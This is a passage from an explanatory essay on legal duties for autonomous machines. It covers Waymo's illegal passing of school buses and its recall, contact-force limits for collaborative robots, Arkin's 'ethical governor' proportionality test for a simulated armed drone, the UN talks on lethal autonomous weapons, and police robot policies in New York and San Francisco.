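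A violation on 1 December is harder to explain as a delay in the rollout, because every affected car had the fix by then. The district's police chief said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, so exactly when the duty begins could not have mattered.

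Waymo announced the recall a few days later. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company maintained its recent fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service near schools. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and formally recorded the update that Waymo had finished installing in November, so it required no new work.

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the data collected that month was apparently meant to help the cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals. This suggests that perception was still part of the problem after Waymo had corrected the priority error. Hafezizadeh reports two or three more violations after the test. By mid-January the district had counted 24 in all, although Blad gives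 23.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate whether the rate fell. The continued violations do not prove that the fix failed at its purpose. The January car waited, sent a question and received a wrong answer, which a corrected priority could not prevent.

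Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and Koopman notes that violations could go unrecorded where school buses have no cameras.

### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Waymo has defended its record by noting that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Koopman replies that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful human driver in each specific situation, not just on average. His position is stronger on the law because the duty applies at every bus, regardless of a car's record elsewhere.

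His own comparison is less convincing. He divides 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 cars to get 12 per cent, and estimates about 1 per cent for human drivers in Austin. But a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day and probably meets far more school buses than a private car. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped school buses it encounters. NHTSA has asked Waymo for its number, and someone would also have to estimate the number for human drivers.

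About 98 per cent of the Austin drivers who received a ticket in the first half of the school year did not get another. "The Waymos were not learning," a district police official told The Texas Tribune. Because the cars run the same software, a fault can recur all over the city until an engineer corrects it, but a correction that works reaches every car.

### A broader rule that needs less perception

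Koopman suggests that Waymo could treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its signals show. Like the 4-centimetre margin around the cube, this rule would forbid some lawful movements to prevent unlawful ones. The car would sometimes wait for a parked or broken-down bus, so it would need another way to establish that no children were nearby, perhaps a call to the bus operator. On 12 January, the car would still have had to recognise the school bus, but it would not have needed to ask about the signals.

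Koopman also suggests keeping the cars away from school bus stops when a bus is due. This would be a geofence with a timetable, like the school zones in the Miami-Dade draft. It would restrict Waymo much less than the district's demand, which would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours every school day. A timetable would miss buses that run late, but Koopman adds that the Austin district has had an app for tracking its buses since 2016, so a zone could follow each bus if the district shared the data.

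## Proportionate force: contact limits for work robots and a proportionality test for armed ones

Under a proportionality test, the same shove or shot can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose, the alternatives and the harm it does. The duty to stop for a loading school bus, by contrast, applies however urgent the trip is. Engineers have capped the force that a work robot may apply to a person, which works well but leaves out most of the legal test. They have also programmed a simulated armed robot to compare the importance of a target with the expected harm to civilians. This comparison includes more of the test, but it relies on numbers that the law does not supply.

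### What proportionality means in three areas of law

Courts in Germany and many other countries apply a proportionality test to state measures that restrict somebody's rights. They ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it can help achieve that aim (suitability), whether a milder measure would work equally well (necessity), and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion (balance). For the care-home robot that looks for fallen residents, an engineer could investigate suitability and necessity by comparing how many falls a camera and a heat sensor detect. If the camera detected a few more, somebody would still have to decide whether finding the extra falls justified filming every resident in bed.

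The law on police use of force is worded more strictly. The European Convention on Human Rights allows lethal force only if it is "no more than absolutely necessary" for a purpose such as defending someone from unlawful violence. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarises human rights law as allowing force only as a last resort and in accordance with proportionality. These are separate conditions, because shooting a shoplifter may be the only way to prevent an escape and still be out of all proportion to the theft. American courts ask whether the force was "objectively reasonable", a test the Supreme Court set out in *Graham v. Connor* (1989).

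The law of armed conflict is more permissive. Soldiers may shoot enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, and an attack that kills civilians can be lawful. But Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on the harm and advantage the attacker could expect beforehand, so an attack expected to cause excessive harm is unlawful even if the bomb misses. The Protocol also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm when choosing weapons and methods.

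The same shot at the same person could therefore be lawful in a battle but criminal in a riot. Somebody would have to determine which body of law applied before an armed robot could assess proportionality.

### Pain thresholds as force limits

Some factory robots work beside people without a fence. In 2016 ISO published a specification, ISO/TS 15066, that limits how hard such a robot may touch a worker, and in 2025 it added those limits to Part 2 of its robot standard, ISO 10218. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that the specification treats any unintended contact as a hazard and requires that it not strain the body beyond the onset of pain. The specification sets limits for 29 locations on the body.

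The limits distinguish two kinds of contact. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots describes "quasi-static" contact as clamping or squeezing, such as trapping a hand, and "transient" contact as a bump or knock. People can tolerate more force in a brief knock than when clamped or squeezed.

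Researchers in Mainz measured the pressure at which pain begins by pressing on the bodies of 100 volunteers, who pushed a button when it started to hurt. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) says that the people who wrote the standards then selected pressure values from the spread of results. Choosing them took judgement because people differ. A limit at the median, for example, would leave half the volunteers in pain before the robot reached it.

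The force limits have a weaker basis. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* credits the study with force limits for clamping as well as pressure limits. But the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF, which ran later trials for DGUV, says the existing limits are preliminary, come from a literature survey and were never verified on people. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* also traces the impact limits to literature surveys. Fraunhofer IFF has since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device, and proposes replacing the existing limits with its results.

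Under the 2016 table, a robot may clamp a hand with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and a face with up to 65 newtons. The limit for the hand doubles to 280 newtons for a brief knock. According to a Fraunhofer IFF presentation, the specification does not allow impacts to the head.

An engineer can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a mass on a spring. If all the energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring, then

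½μ*v*² = *F*²/(2*k*), so *v* = *F*/√(μ*k*)

Here *v* is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other, *F* the force limit and *k* the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass μ is 1/(1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ), where *m*ₕ is the effective mass of the body part and *m*ᵣ that of the robot. Under the specification, *m*ᵣ is the robot's load plus half the mass of its moving parts.

If the moving parts weigh 20 kilograms and the load weighs 5, *m*ᵣ is 15 kilograms. The specification gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre; InMotion's *Cobot Safety* lists the same stiffness. The combined mass is about 0.58 kilograms, so the highest permissible speed is 280/√(0.58 × 75,000), or about 1.3 metres per second.

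The chest has the same force limit as the hand. It is softer, at 25 newtons per millimetre, but its effective mass is 40 kilograms, so it recoils less easily. The same calculation gives a maximum speed of about 0.54 metres per second. If the robot could hit either, the engineer has to use the lower of the two speeds, which a drive can enforce outside the learned policy. The calculation assumes that the body part is free to recoil. A hand resting on a steel table can't recoil, so the clamping limit of 140 newtons would apply instead.

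Limiting force is not enough if the robot holds something sharp. Nelson Shea asks whether it is acceptable for a weak robot to handle a knife. If an edge 0.1 millimetres wide touches the skin along 10 millimetres, a push of 10 newtons produces a pressure of 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, far more than the specification allows on a hand.

### A cap on harm does not weigh it

The contact limits translate a safety duty well, because an inspector can check them with an instrument and they apply whatever the robot's software is doing. But they only partly capture proportionality, because they do not account for the purpose of the contact or the alternatives to it.

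A packing robot that bumps workers' hands several times a shift, always just below the limit, complies with the contact limits even if moving it half a metre would prevent every bump. A care robot that grabs the arm of a man falling down the stairs, hard enough to bruise him, exceeds the limits, but a court weighing necessity and benefit would probably judge it more leniently than the packing robot.

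This matters little in a factory, because saving time on a production line never justifies injuring a worker. The standard could therefore settle the balance in advance for every case. The Machinery Regulation's duty to design hazards out first also covers part of the necessity test. A fixed cap is a poor substitute for weighing each case when the purpose can justify harm, as in rescue, policing and war.

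### The ethical governor

In 2009, Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype that weighs the harm an attack would cause against its purpose. They called it an "ethical governor", after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within its limits. The US Army Research Office funded the work, and the prototype ran on a simulated armed drone.

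The governor is a filter between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It works in four steps:

1. It turns sensor and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted attack zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". The target's identification must also exceed a level of certainty that somebody sets before the mission.
2. It checks these statements against prohibitions. Those from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them takes special two-key permission. Those from the mission's own rules of engagement are in short-term memory. If any active prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
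3. It looks for a rule that positively requires an attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If it finds none, the drone holds its fire.
4. It tests whether the attack would be proportionate.

When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the rule responsible so that the planning software or a human commander can choose something else.

For the proportionality test, each target has a military necessity score from 1 to 5. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for release positions that would neutralise the target. It discards any that would violate a prohibition, estimates the destruction from each of the rest and keeps the least destructive one. The estimate combines damage to buildings with casualties among civilians and soldiers. The governor then uses a table whose values its designers describe as purely hypothetical.

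| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

If the damage is too great, the governor tries the next weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack. Because "High" is the table's top category, no amount of civilian harm would fail this test for a target of necessity 5, although the legal ban on excessive harm has no exception for important targets.

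### What the simulations showed

The designers demonstrated the governor in two scenarios. In the first, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a permitted attack zone. The control software, which the designers had set to attack every identified enemy, proposed an attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

In the second, the drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejected positions from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged the hospital or the apartments, then found one that spared both. The bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi, but the governor allowed the strike because the target's military necessity permitted limited civilian harm.

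That choice shows a weakness in the search, which stops at the first weapon whose damage is acceptable. In the designers' sample figures, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of neutralising a small convoy and could hurt civilians within 2,000 feet (610 metres). A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance but a radius of only 20 feet (6 metres), and the drone carried four. If each missile's chance were independent, firing all four would succeed about 59 per cent of the time and probably spare the taxi. The governor would not make this comparison. The duty to take precautions calls for considering the missiles, though a commander might still have good reasons to prefer the bomb.

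The scenarios show that the governor could apply its rules to facts it already had, but not that a drone could establish those facts, because the designers assumed that accurate target identification would eventually be possible. Even the simulated arm that pushed a cube often misjudged where the cube was, and locating a cube is easier than distinguishing a soldier from a mourner.

### One weight reverses the verdict

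The governor's estimate puts buildings, civilians and soldiers on one scale, so someone has to decide how many wrecked buildings count as much as one death, and much can depend on that choice. Critics of such calculations object that these values have no common unit.

Suppose an enemy gun is firing from a village. An armed drone can attack at once, saving six soldiers and killing two civilians, or wait until the gun moves into open country, saving three soldiers and killing no civilians. A programmer scores each option as the number of soldiers saved minus *w* times the number of civilians killed.

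| Weight on a civilian's life | Attack now | Wait | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 3 | Attack now |
| *w* = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 | Wait |

The result changes at a weight of 1.5. A programmer could defend a weight of 1 because every life counts equally, or a weight of 2 because civilians take no part in the fighting and the law gives them special protection. Neither weight follows from the treaty's word "excessive". The score also only ranks the options, so the top-ranked option could still be unlawful.

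Human commanders also disagree about such cases, but a commander decides about one village and can explain the decision to a court. A programmer who sets a weight in software, such as a fixed penalty in a training reward, makes the same choice for every village without having seen any of them.

Arkin's general reply to critics is that robots should be compared with human soldiers. Course slides from Tufts University quote him as saying that he does not expect an unmanned system to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield". His publisher, Routledge, says in its summary of his book that robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity" are within reach. This is a good argument where the rule is clear. Soldiers sometimes shoot prisoners out of anger or fear, and software that reliably blocked such shots would save lives. The argument is weaker when advantage must be weighed against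 harm, because people would have to agree on the right answers before they could score a robot against soldiers.

### Context and responsibility

The facts that matter for proportionality can also change without any visible sign. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus would look the same on camera both times. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office has also questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments that international law requires.

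Arkin's design partly addresses this objection. The governor can receive outside intelligence, load rules for a particular mission, and have the drone gather more evidence when it is unsure of a target. A certainty threshold still does not help if the drone correctly identifies the bus but has old information about who is inside. The ICRC would avoid the problem by restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars, and by banning their use against people.

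It is also hard to say who is responsible for the judgement, because one person writes the table, another scores the target and a third launches the drone. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe a prototype that advises on responsibility before a mission. The governor permits an attack only if somebody has assumed responsibility for it. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would also go to military lawyers for review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks.

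These measures let investigators identify who accepted responsibility. But a person who did so in the morning could not have foreseen the funeral that afternoon, and may never have weighed the harm that the software allowed. It is unclear whether the US military ever planned to use the design. Arkin said that researchers on such projects hand in their work and "get little or no feedback". He told Robohub that his team had also developed a version of the governor for health care.

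### Human judgement in the UN talks

Governments have mostly discussed how to keep the proportionality judgement with people. Their talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the treaty's expert group, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to achieve this by having a human assess the legal obligations and by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon could not significantly change its mission without human involvement, including through machine learning. People had to be able to deactivate it in time, or it had to disable itself.

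Apart from the human assessment, these measures are a geofence, a stop and a lock on learning, similar to the controls on civilian robots. They limit how much can change between a person's judgement and the strike, but none of them performs a proportionality test. A commander can check whether civilians are present when approving attacks on tanks in one valley for the next 20 minutes, but not when approving attacks across a province for a month.

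The group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But states including Russia and the United States insisted on removing references to ethical considerations and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Of these removals, predictability matters most for proportionality, because commanders can't weigh the harm a weapon may cause unless they can predict what it will do.

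States also read the remaining words differently. In a United Nations transcript of the final day, Türkiye says that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from days earlier, had asked for "human" to apply to both control and judgement. The phrase Türkiye quotes leaves room for control by something other than a human. At a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that each state should decide what form human control takes. This is an interpretation gap between states, since a veto over every shot and a single approval at launch could both count as control.

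On 21 November, the treaty's members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument but did not decide whether it will be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. In October, 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, according to an ICRC statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

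Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, ThePrint reports. That law already prohibits excessive civilian harm, whatever the weapon, and a UN General Assembly resolution reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. But these duties fall on states and people, and governments have not agreed how close to the strike, in time and place, a person's judgement must be. Until they do, an engineer cannot tell how large an area or how long a mission one approval may cover.

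### A police policy that rules out weapons

New York's police avoid the question of robotic force by not arming their robots. NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots*, a policy dated 4 February 2026, covers three machines, including the four-legged "Digidog" from Boston Dynamics. A trained officer at the scene controls the robot manually and continuously. The policy bans using the robots as weapons, for crowd control, for routine patrol or to immobilise a suspect. It is much easier to check compliance with these limits on authority than with a proportionality test.

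The ban restricts what officers may do but doesn't limit what the hardware can do. One of the robots, the PackBot, can lift up to 44 pounds (20 kilograms) with its arm, and the policy describes no device that would prevent it from carrying explosives. In 2016, Dallas police killed a sniper with explosives carried by a robot built for bomb disposal.

San Francisco took a different approach on 29 November 2022, when its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots with potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances. The police chief called this a "last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). Only three senior officers could have authorised it, according to Government Fleet, so the city would have left the proportionality judgement to them. The board reversed its decision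 a week later after widespread criticism, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022).

An unarmed robot can still intrude on people's privacy. New York's police robots can send live video and sound from inside a home, and the police do not seek a court's permission first because they use the robots only in emergencies. If officers request help from a specialist unit, the unit's supervisor decides whether using a robot is "appropriate", which the policy does not define. Officers must log the time, place, purpose, operator and authorising officer of each deployment, but the police do not keep the video. This protects the people on camera from having the footage shared later. However, somebody who complained that the intrusion was excessive could find out who approved it but could not use the footage to show what the officers saw.
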